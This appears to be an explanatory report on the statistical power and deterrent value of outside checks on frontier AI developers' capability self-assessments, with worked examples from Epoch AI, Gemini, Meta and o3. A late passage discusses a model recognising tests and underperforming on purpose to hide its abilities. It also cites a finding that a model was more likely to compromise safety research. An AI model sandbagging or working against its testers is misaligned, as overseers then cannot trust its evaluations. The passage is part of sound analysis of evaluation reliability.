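# Statistical power and deterrent effect of outside checks on frontier AI developers' self-assessments

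## Developers' self-assessments and the statistics of checking them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. Several developers publish the results alongside the model, in a document called a system card or model card. The tests and the published report together make up the developer's self-assessment.

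Outsiders seldom see more than the report, but they can examine the numbers in it. A forensic test is an outsider's statistical check for signs that someone selected or shaded the reported results. It is designed to detect reporting bias, a systematic gap between the reported result and the one a neutral, competent tester would have reported. Reporting bias can be unintentional, since careless testing can produce the same gap as dishonesty.

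### How a score becomes a decision

Scores matter because developers' safety policies attach consequences to them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model in scope goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. If no score has crossed its threshold, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for deeper study, or find that the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model at either level, and at "Critical" it also needs them during development. The committee weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, so a shaded score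 would influence the decision but might not settle it. These steps come from the April 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI was rewriting by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, for its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also had experts try the model on a hardened browser and operating system. Based on the combined evidence, it declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it limited access to the most advanced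 cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still announced the model's release two days after the designation.

Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A reader who relies on that conclusion has to trust both models' scores.

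Many safety policies define their thresholds more vaguely than this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and phrases like "may consider" let the company decide later what to do. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now refer to these policies, so their vagueness is a problem for regulators as well as statisticians.

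### Which way a developer might lean

Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests, but a high score is not always in their interest. On an ordinary benchmark, such as a standard test of coding or mathematics, a high score helps to sell the model, so it is natural to suspect the developer of inflating it. A high score on a dangerous capability evaluation can bring delay, costly safeguards and restricted access, so the natural suspicion is that the reported score is too low.

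McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describe how a developer can make a model look less dangerous without falsifying anything. The developer reports only results obtained with safeguards switched on, which understate how dangerous the model would be once somebody found a way around them. They also cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that firms sometimes shade safety evidence under commercial pressure, but they are not evidence that an AI developer has done so. McCaslin and colleagues treat some forms of selective testing, such as trying many model variants and keeping the most flattering one, as a practice known from ordinary benchmarks that might spread to safety tests.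 Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people often think of it as something a developer would do to get a more favourable result from a third party.

Some critics suspect the reverse, that developers advertise danger. Mint's *AI doomsaying* argues that stories about AI's destructive power show investors the technology's strength just as the companies prepare to list their shares. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this and related theories clearly false, arguing that experts with no company ties are just as worried and that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that pauses and slowdowns would cost the developers far too much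 for the warnings to be good marketing.

Both sides are arguing about public warnings of catastrophe, and neither offers evidence on whether anyone inflates scores in system cards. The cost argument also applies to scores, but less strongly than it first appears, since Astra reached the market with a Critical label. The better default is still to suspect that scores for dangerous capabilities are biased downward, though it would be reasonable to test for upward bias too.

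A one-sided test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if the tester chooses its direction before seeing the scores. Suppose a test for scores that are too low raises a false alarm 2.5% of the time, and a test for scores that are too high does so another 2.5% of the time. A tester who chooses between them after seeing the scores has a false-alarm rate of 5%, even if the write-up reports 2.5%.

### Four forensic tests

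The most direct way to check a developer's self-assessment is for an independent party to run the same test on the same model and compare the scores. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a routine version in which an independent evaluator repeats 2% of all submissions, covers every submitting organisation at least once per cycle, and flags any result outside the reported margin of error.

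Without re-running a test of dangerous capabilities, a tester can check whether a model's score is oddly low compared with what the general capability trend predicts. The trend also needs checking, because a general capability index may include developers' own numbers. For example, the index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI includes developer-reported scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

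A third possibility is to look for unusually many scores just below a threshold, where they favor the developer, and few just above it. This requires a numerical threshold, which the vaguer safety policies do not include.

Finally, a tester can count the favourable results a developer has reported and check whether there are more than honest testing with that much noise would be likely to produce.

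### Standard error, power and the smallest bias a test can find

All of these tests have to separate bias from chance. A model that takes the same test twice will usually get slightly different scores because its answers are partly random. Scores also vary with the choice of questions, which are only a sample of those the tester could have asked. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. If the scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the value the test is estimating.

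Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs. For GPT-5, OpenAI published 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The gap is 1.2 points. Because this is an ordinary benchmark, the suspicion is that the published score is too high. The calculation below makes the same simplification as Epoch AI, treating that standard error as the whole uncertainty in the gap.

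A tester who accepts a 2.5% rate of false alarms (flags on unbiased reports) flags the report only if the published score exceeds the re-run score by more than 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × 2.2 = 4.3 points. Power is the probability of flagging a report that has a bias of a stated size, so it equals one minus the probability of a missed detection (failing to flag such a report).

Suppose the published score were 3 points too high. The measured gap would vary around 3 with a standard error of 2.2, and the test flags only gaps above 4.3, so it would detect the inflation about 28% of the time. GPT-5's actual gap of 1.2 points raises no flag, but a 3-point inflation remains quite possible.

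The same reasoning gives a general rule. Write b for the true bias in the suspected direction and SE for the standard error of the measured gap. The power is

Φ(b/SE − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. A common target for power is 80%, and 80% of the curve lies below 0.84. Setting b/SE − 1.96 equal to 0.84 and solving for b gives the minimum detectable bias:

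b = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE.

For GPT-5 this comes to 6.2 points. It is higher than the cut-off of 4.3 points because the test would miss a true bias of exactly 4.3 points half the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so finding a bias half as large takes about four times as many questions.

Epoch AI found no significant gap for any of the eight models and concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. Its standard errors ran from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the minimum detectable bias for a single model was between 5.6 and 9.0 points. The comparison is good evidence against gross inflation of scores on this benchmark, but for any single model it could not have ruled out inflation of two or three points. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, recommends that evaluators state the smallest effect their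 design could detect, which readers need to know to interpret a finding of "no significant difference".

### Few models, no ground truth, different methods

GPQA Diamond is close to the easiest self-assessment to check, since outsiders can run the test themselves on any model they can buy access to. Dangerous capability evaluations are harder to check, partly because so few are available to examine. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared the published safety testing of eight developers, taking one 2025 model from each. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) named the biological tests they had used. Meta mentioned testing but gave no details, and the institute found no such tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Only three of the eight reported any testing for automated AI research. A tester looking for clustering or an excess of favourable results across the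 industry may therefore have only three or four reports to work with.

No one knows the true scores. Reporting bias is the gap between the score a developer reports and the score a neutral, competent tester would have found. But competent testers differ in how much ability they can draw out of a model with prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training, a process known as elicitation. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. An independent re-run is therefore a second estimate with its own flaws. Epoch AI, for example, says its GPQA runs would not reveal a systematic error in its own method.

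For dangerous capabilities, the second estimate is often unavailable as well. OpenAI's policy calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, while the public gets a version that does. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the model version, the surrounding software or the questions may be private. The same problem affects measures that developers propose as common standards. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed basing shared capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, the published values come from OpenAI's internal code and third parties cannot verify them.

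Testing methods also differ. Epoch AI found that even for simple multiple-choice tests, different organisations' software uses different question wording and different default settings for the randomness of answers. Published GPQA Diamond scores still mostly agree with independent runs, though in 2024 Epoch AI measured 55% for a model whose developer had claimed 65%, and attributed the gap to settings. Safety tests vary more. Google DeepMind's report uses a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, whereas OpenAI rewrote it with open-ended questions to make it harder. The two companies' scores are therefore barely comparable, and a trend line through both would mostly reflect the change of format.

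### Detecting bias and deterring it

A check with low statistical power is a poor way to tell whether a particular report is biased, but it may still discourage developers from biasing their reports.

A developer that inflates its score by 3 points raises its chance of a flag from 2.5% to 28%. Deterrence depends on the increase, because an honest developer also runs the 2.5% risk. Whether the increase is enough depends on what the developer gains from the extra 3 points and how much a flag would hurt it, through penalties or damage to its reputation. If exposure were ruinous, even a weak test might deter a good deal. Deterrence also depends on whether the developer expects anyone to run the test, and a strong test deters very little if nobody acts on the result. A developer that fears exposure can also publish less instead of reporting honestly, which makes the next test even weaker.

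## Deciding what bias to test for and ruling out innocent causes

Before calculating anything, a tester needs to choose a specific bias to test for and list the ordinary reasons two honest scores might differ. Both depend on the choices a developer makes between running a test and publishing the score. Six of those choices can shift a dangerous capability score without anyone fabricating data, and most leave some trace in the report.

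| Choice | Trace in the report |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | No description of tools, prompts or room for reasoning; a low score beside strong results on ordinary benchmarks that need similar skills |
| One attempt instead of several | One attempt per task on the danger tests but several elsewhere; a change from the developer's earlier plan |
| A chosen subset of questions | Counts that do not add up to the benchmark's full size |
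| A chosen checkpoint (a saved version of the model) | Different version names or dates for the tested and the released model |
| Several runs, one reported | Usually nothing; at most a single figure with no number of runs and no spread |
| Omission | A test that the developer mentions elsewhere, with no result |

### Weak elicitation: Meta's hacking tests

One of the largest documented effects comes from *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests that Meta published in April 2024. The tests covered several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's own Llama 3. In some tasks, a model had to find and exploit a flaw in a short program. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or the defence against it.

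Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to answer with a single string that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning. They first repeated Meta's method. Then they let the models reason at length, use a debugger and a Python interpreter, and make several independent attempts. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the "buffer overflow" tasks, where 1.00 is perfect:

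| Set-up | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 1 | 0.05 |
| Google's rerun with Meta's prompt | 1 | 0.02 |
| Google's rerun with Meta's prompt | 20 | 0.20 |
| Google's set-up with reasoning and tools | 1 | 0.71 |
| Google's set-up with reasoning and tools | 10 | 1.00 |

Critics of Meta cite this rise from 5% to 100%. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* attributes the low scores to Meta's own models, but the rise was in the score of GPT-4 Turbo, a competitor's model. Most of the rise came from reasoning and tools, since twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%.

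A retest can also exaggerate the original error. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. But Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects crashes more reliably, and this alone doubled the score with Meta's prompt to 0.32. When they removed an unintended easy solution from the tasks, the top score fell to 0.55.

There is no sign that Meta shaded its results, although it had an interest in the general conclusion because it releases models that anyone can download. Google's rerun of the original method gave almost the same score, and Meta had published the code. The next version of Meta's tests, CyberSecEval 3, is harder to excuse as an oversight. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Meta listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation and then used the same method again. The practical conclusion may still have been right,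 since Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers.

### One attempt or several: DeepMind's AI research score

To test whether its models can automate AI research, Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) says that DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, based on single attempts, and later changed it to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

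The table in the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists a score of 0.73. Google described the change from 0.15 as a correction and said it had recalculated the score using the methodology of METR, the non-profit that created RE-Bench. METR's method takes the best result from a batch of runs that fits into a fixed total of working time. The card's text still puts the model's average at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance", which fits the old score but not the new one.

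Google made this correction itself, and a higher score makes the model look more dangerous, so the episode is poor evidence that Google meant to understate the danger. Google still found that the model had not reached its alert threshold, a warning level that it sets well below the dangerous capability. The card does not give the threshold for this test, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.73 came close.

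The correction also bears on a dispute about Anthropic. On a subset of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51. Stein-Perlman blames weak elicitation. Anthropic cited differences in infrastructure and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The Gemini score rose almost fivefold, apparently just because Google counted attempts differently, so a difference in counting could also explain much of Anthropic's gap. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* also attributes the gap to elicitation, but acknowledges that how METR reports results seemed complicated and that the author had not investigated it.

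Whether to count success on a single attempt or on any of ten depends on the attacker. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An attacker who can easily check each result benefits from all ten attempts, but one who has a single chance does not. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts on tests of this kind and later used one, and a change like that is a good reason to ask for an explanation.

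### Chosen questions and chosen checkpoints

Leaving out questions can raise or lower a score, depending on which ones are dropped. Google omitted two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they need internet access, which it does not allow during these tests for security reasons. That reason does not depend on how well the model did, and Google disclosed it, so there is little reason to suspect bias.

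Another discrepancy in the same card is unexplained. Google describes a hacking benchmark of 50 challenges, but the counts in its table add up to 48. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 of those 48, or 44%. Its score would be 46% if it had solved both missing challenges and 42% if it had failed both, so leaving them out moved the score by about 2 points at most.

The card covers a March and a May version of the model. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version and otherwise relied on the March results, reasoning that they had been far enough below the warning levels. On the hacking benchmark, the May version solved 22 of 48 challenges, one more than the March version, so the substitution made little difference there. The card has no May results for biology or AI research, so the two versions can't be compared in those areas.

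### The most favourable of several runs

Suppose a developer runs the same test five times and publishes only the most favourable score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of n runs will on average be e(n) standard deviations above the mean, where

e(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The formula weights each possible score x by the chance that one run lands there and the other n − 1 runs fall below it. For five runs, e(5) is 1.163, so if the run-to-run standard deviation is 2 points, the published score is too high by 1.163 × 2 = 2.3 points on average. On a dangerous capability evaluation, the developer would keep the lowest run instead, and the score would be 2.3 points too low on average. Each further run adds less to the shift, which is 1.1 points with two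 runs, 3.1 with ten and 3.7 with twenty.

The 2 points in this calculation must be the variation between runs on the same questions, because a developer who only reruns the test cannot exploit chance in which questions were chosen.

A shift of 2.3 points is hard to detect. An honest developer that ran the test once would score at least that far below the mean about 12% of the time. An independent rerun with a standard error of 2.2 points, like Epoch AI's for GPT-5, would detect the shift only about 18% of the time.

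Reading the report more closely may not help either. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that carry out experiments and write up the results. Both systems favoured experiments that had scored well on the test data, which is the same kind of selection. The researchers then had a language model look for this and three other flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. These figures come from machine-written papers and combine all four flaws, so they are only a rough guide to system cards.

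Averaging many runs leaves a developer much less room to pick a favorable result. For its multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests, Google reported the mean of 100 runs. If single runs varied by 2 points, such a mean would vary by only 0.2 points. A developer that produced five such means and reported the lowest would lower its score by less than a quarter of a point.

The best-known real case of selection biased scores upward on an ordinary leaderboard, LMArena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold scores they did not like. If all 27 variants had been equally good, picking the top score would have inflated it by about 2.0 standard deviations of the noise. Variants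 actually differ, so part of a winner's lead is real. Picking the best variant is harmless if the company then releases that variant and measures it afresh. But the score Meta advertised for Llama 4 Maverick came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different one to the public.

### Omission

The bias from omitting a test result has no typical size, because the missing score could have been anything. For example, Stein-Perlman notes that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not share the results.

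Missing results may also be late. The first version of the Gemini card, which Google published on 16 April 2025, mentioned tests under the company's safety framework but contained no dangerous capability results. Google promised a separate report soon. Fortune reported that governance experts had accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing the model without such documentation, a charge Google called "inaccurate". Google had added the results to the card by 9 May. The delay was fair to criticise, but a tester who had counted the results as suppressed in April would have been wrong.

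To count omissions fairly, a tester needs a list of what the report should contain, written independently of the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, as its list and compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with it, one benchmark at a time.

A checklist will not catch a result that is reported but easy to overlook. In 2026, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticized Anthropic for reporting declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One was a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A test that uses only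 the scores cannot detect this kind of bias in emphasis.

### Why a gap is not yet evidence: o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, then its strongest reasoning model, and claimed that it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI reported that the released o3 had scored about 10% in its own test.

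Chance does not explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI's score is based on 180 problems and Epoch AI's on 290, so the standard error of the gap is roughly 3.7 points, and the gap is about four standard errors wide. Any sensible forensic test would flag it, but the two scores came from tests that differed in at least four ways.

One difference was the model itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease version of o3, wrote that the public o3 "is a different model", tuned for chat and use in products. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports OpenAI's explanation that the public model was "tuned for speed". The available computing power also differed. TechCrunch reported ARC Prize's finding that every public version was smaller than the one it had tested. Epoch AI thought OpenAI might also have given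 the model more computing time on each problem, or used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts.

Finally, the problem sets differed. OpenAI may have used the 180 problems of a November 2024 edition, whereas Epoch AI used the 290 of a February 2025 edition. If the newer edition contained all the older problems, this difference cannot explain the whole drop from 25% to 10%. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 solved, so even if o3 could solve none of the 110 new problems, it would score 45 out of 290, or about 16%.

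OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The headline score of 25% may have been accurate for a prerelease model with a great deal of computing power, but it was about 15 points too high for the o3 that customers could use. A tester therefore has to decide whether to check the score as a claim about the prerelease model or the released one before measuring any gap.

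A less innocent possible cause is that the problems were used in training, which could inflate a score. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see both problems and solutions except for a holdout set. The 15-point gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them, because the other differences would produce a gap in the same direction. A better test would run the same model with the same set-up on the holdout problems and the ones OpenAI could see, allowing for any difference in difficulty.

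As with o3, OpenAI's reported FrontierMath score for the smaller o3-mini, 32%, differed from Epoch AI's result. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI suggested much the same causes and added, "We lack full insight into their methods." The benchmark has also kept changing, and Epoch AI now lists 338 problems. Scores also depend on how solved problems are counted. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, while 57% had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. The larger figure pools many different models, so it overstates how much extra attempts would help any one of them.

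The analysis of Anthropic's system card shows that outsiders had the same difficulties in 2026. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic did not offer to the public. Anthropic had also added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. The safeguard alone could give an outsider testing the public model a lower score than Anthropic's. It could also hide a real bias on a dangerous capability evaluation. If Anthropic had reported too low a score, the weakened public model might score just as low, which would appear to confirm the report.

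### Dishonesty, wishful thinking, error and a model that holds back

If a tester has ruled out all these differences and a dangerous capability score still looks too low, the developer may have misreported it deliberately. That would mean someone knew of a higher result, or knew that the method would understate the model's capability, and published the low figure anyway. The evidence would be in internal records, such as the log of an unreported run.

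Motivated judgement can bias a self-assessment without anyone hiding anything. Staff might search hard for mistakes when a score is inconveniently high, and stop improving the set-up once the score is comfortably low. Each decision can be defensible by itself, but the errors will mostly favour the developer.

Honest under-elicitation comes from a lack of time, skill or imagination, so it should also appear on tests where a low score doesn't benefit the developer. Comparing how hard a developer tries on different kinds of test therefore helps distinguish it from bias. Google's Gemini card allows such a comparison. On an ordinary coding benchmark, Google's software made several attempts and had the model choose among them. On RE-Bench, by Stein-Perlman's account, Google at first counted single attempts. This difference fits motivated judgement, but it would also arise if two teams had followed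 different conventions, and Google later corrected the RE-Bench score.

The model itself might also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, deceiving the developer along with everyone else. An independent rerun might not help, because the model could recognise that test too and produce the same low score. The score would understate the danger, but this is not reporting bias under the definition used here, since a neutral, competent tester could have reported the same number.

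There is little evidence on this possibility. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 2 of 11 challenges that test whether a model can understand and act on its own situation, but a model hiding its abilities would also do badly on them. The UK finding about Mythos 5 is more worrying, because Simula describes compromising safety research as actively working against attempts to test the model. However, a sevenfold increase from a very low rate can still leave the rate low, and the finding does not show that the model lowered any of its scores.

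All four causes can produce the same low score, so a forensic test cannot tell them apart from the score alone. The difference matters for deterrence because fear of exposure cannot prevent a mistake that nobody at the company knows about.

### Writing down a testable bias

Before looking at the scores, the tester should write a short specification that someone else could follow. For a developer that reports one score on a 400-question biology test, it might read:

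- Claim to check: the published score equals the average that the same checkpoint would get over many runs, with safeguards off and with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts.
- Direction: the published score is too low.
- Size: 2.3 points.
- Mechanism: the developer ran the test five times, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, and published the lowest score.
- Innocent rivals: the developer ran the test once and was unlucky; it tested an earlier checkpoint; it counted refusals as wrong answers; the rerun used better tools, more attempts or a newer edition of the questions.
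- Records that would separate them: the number of runs and the score of each, the checkpoint's name, the count of refusals, and the settings and question list for both tests.

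## Calculating what a check on one report can detect

Once a tester has written down the bias to look for, the standard error determines how likely the check is to find it. Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs is a convenient example because Epoch AI published every number the calculation needs.

### Eight published scores against independent runs

From each developer, Epoch AI took the best-performing model that it had also tested itself. It then applied a z-test, which divides the gap between the two scores by the standard error:

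z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / SE.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction. Epoch AI counted a gap as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, which requires a z above 1.96 or below -1.96. A one-sided test for inflation uses only the upper cut-off.

The last two columns of the table below come from applying the formulas for minimum detectable bias and power to Epoch AI's standard errors. The other figures are Epoch AI's, rounded.

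| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | SE | z | p-value | Minimum detectable bias | Power against a 3-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 6.2 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 | 9.0 | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 7.8 | 19% |
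| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 5.6 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 7.3 | 21% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 7.6 | 20% |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 | 7.6 | 20% |

The largest z was 1.00, so no gap came close to significance. The Mistral row is not really a self-assessment, because Mistral had not reported a GPQA score and Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is not evidence of how developers report their scores now.

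With a standard error of 2.7 points, the median in the table, the test flags a 3-point inflation only about 20% of the time. Even for Grok 4, which has the smallest standard error, it would flag one only about a third of the time. Epoch AI mentions that a developer could inflate a score by asking the model each question many times and counting only its most common answer. It found no evidence of this, but if the method added 3 points, the test would usually have missed it. Pooling the gaps could reveal a smaller bias that all the developers share, but not which developers' scores were wrong.

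In a separate experiment, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the same benchmark with different prompts and randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, differences that were not statistically significant with only 198 questions. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. A developer could therefore publish the 80% score, and an outsider who reran the benchmark once would struggle to contradict it.

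### Noise in the developer's own score

The figures in the table treat the developer's score as free of error, as Epoch AI's test does, but a developer's run has its own luck. For two independent scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the gap as

SE of gap = √(SE of published score² + SE of rerun²).

If both scores have a standard error of 2.7 points, the gap between them has a standard error of 3.8 points. The minimum detectable bias then rises from 7.6 to 10.7 points, and the power to detect a 3-point inflation falls from 20% to 12%.

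That correction may go too far, because it assumes that the developer and Epoch AI drew their questions separately, when both used the same 198. Miller splits the noise in a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. If the questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, the first part contributes a variance of 1/12 per question and the second 1/6. Asking each question K times divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged, so repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. Sixteen runs, Epoch AI's usual number on this benchmark, would remove about 63%.

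Epoch AI's standard errors evidently include the random variation from which questions are in the test. Epoch AI lists a standard error of 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 73.2%. A single run of 198 questions with that score has a standard error of 3.1 points if the questions are treated as a random sample. When the developer and the outside tester use the same questions, much of this variation cancels in the gap between their scores, and a tester with results for each question could remove it from the standard error of the gap.

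So leaving out the developer's noise understates the standard error, while counting the shared luck overstates it. The overstatement seems to be larger, since all eight gaps in the table are within one standard error of zero. That would happen only about 5% of the time if the gaps were independent and as noisy as Epoch AI's figures imply. The true power may therefore be higher than the table shows, but the published averages are not enough to calculate by how much.

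### Thirty tasks

Dangerous capability evaluations often have far fewer than 198 items, because each task can take a skilled person hours. Suppose a developer runs a model on 30 hacking tasks, an outsider runs it on 30 comparable ones, and the model succeeds about half the time. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 points. The gap between the two scores has a standard error of 12.9 points, so the minimum detectable bias is 2.80 × 12.9, or about 36 points. If the developer reported 32% for a model whose true score is 50%, the outsider would probably not detect the bias.

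The same calculation for other sizes, again with two independent runs and a success rate near 50%, gives:

| Tasks in each run | Minimum detectable bias |
|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points |
| 30 | 36 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 198 | 14 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 4,400 | 3 points |

OpenAI's new exploit test for Astra, which uses 20 recently disclosed flaws, would be in the top row. A 400-question biology test looks much better, but its power is only about 10% if the suspected bias is 2.3 points, as in the specification above.

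Understated scores are also harder to detect when the true success rate is low. If a model succeeds on 10% of tasks, a developer can understate its score by at most 10 percentage points, by reporting zero. With 30 tasks on each side, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better than the bell curve, flags a report of zero only if the rerun produces at least six successes. Such a model produces that many about 7% of the time, so a developer that hid every success would go undetected about 93% of the time.

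These figures also assume that the tasks are independent. If several tasks depend on the same trick, a model tends to pass or fail them together, so 30 tasks provide less information than 30 independent ones would. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error. If the 30 hacking tasks came in six families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the minimum detectable bias would rise from 36 to about 54 points.

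A tester can reduce the noise by running each task several times. In Miller's example of a 198-question comparison between two models, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeating multiple-choice questions is cheap, but ten attempts at a hacking task that takes hours can be expensive.

### What a flag or a pass means

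Power is the chance that a check flags a report if the report is biased. Readers of the result usually want to know the chance that a flagged report is biased, which also depends on how common biased reports are.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reports are biased by an amount that the test detects 20% of the time. The test flags 40 of those 200 and, at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, also flags 20 of the 800 unbiased reports. Of the 60 flagged reports, 67% are therefore biased, compared with 20% of all reports. Of the 940 reports that pass, 160 are biased, so a pass lowers the chance of bias only from 20% to 17%.

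More power makes a pass much more informative:

| Power | Chance of bias after a flag | Chance of bias after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 17% |
| 50% | 83% | 11% |
| 80% | 89% | 5% |

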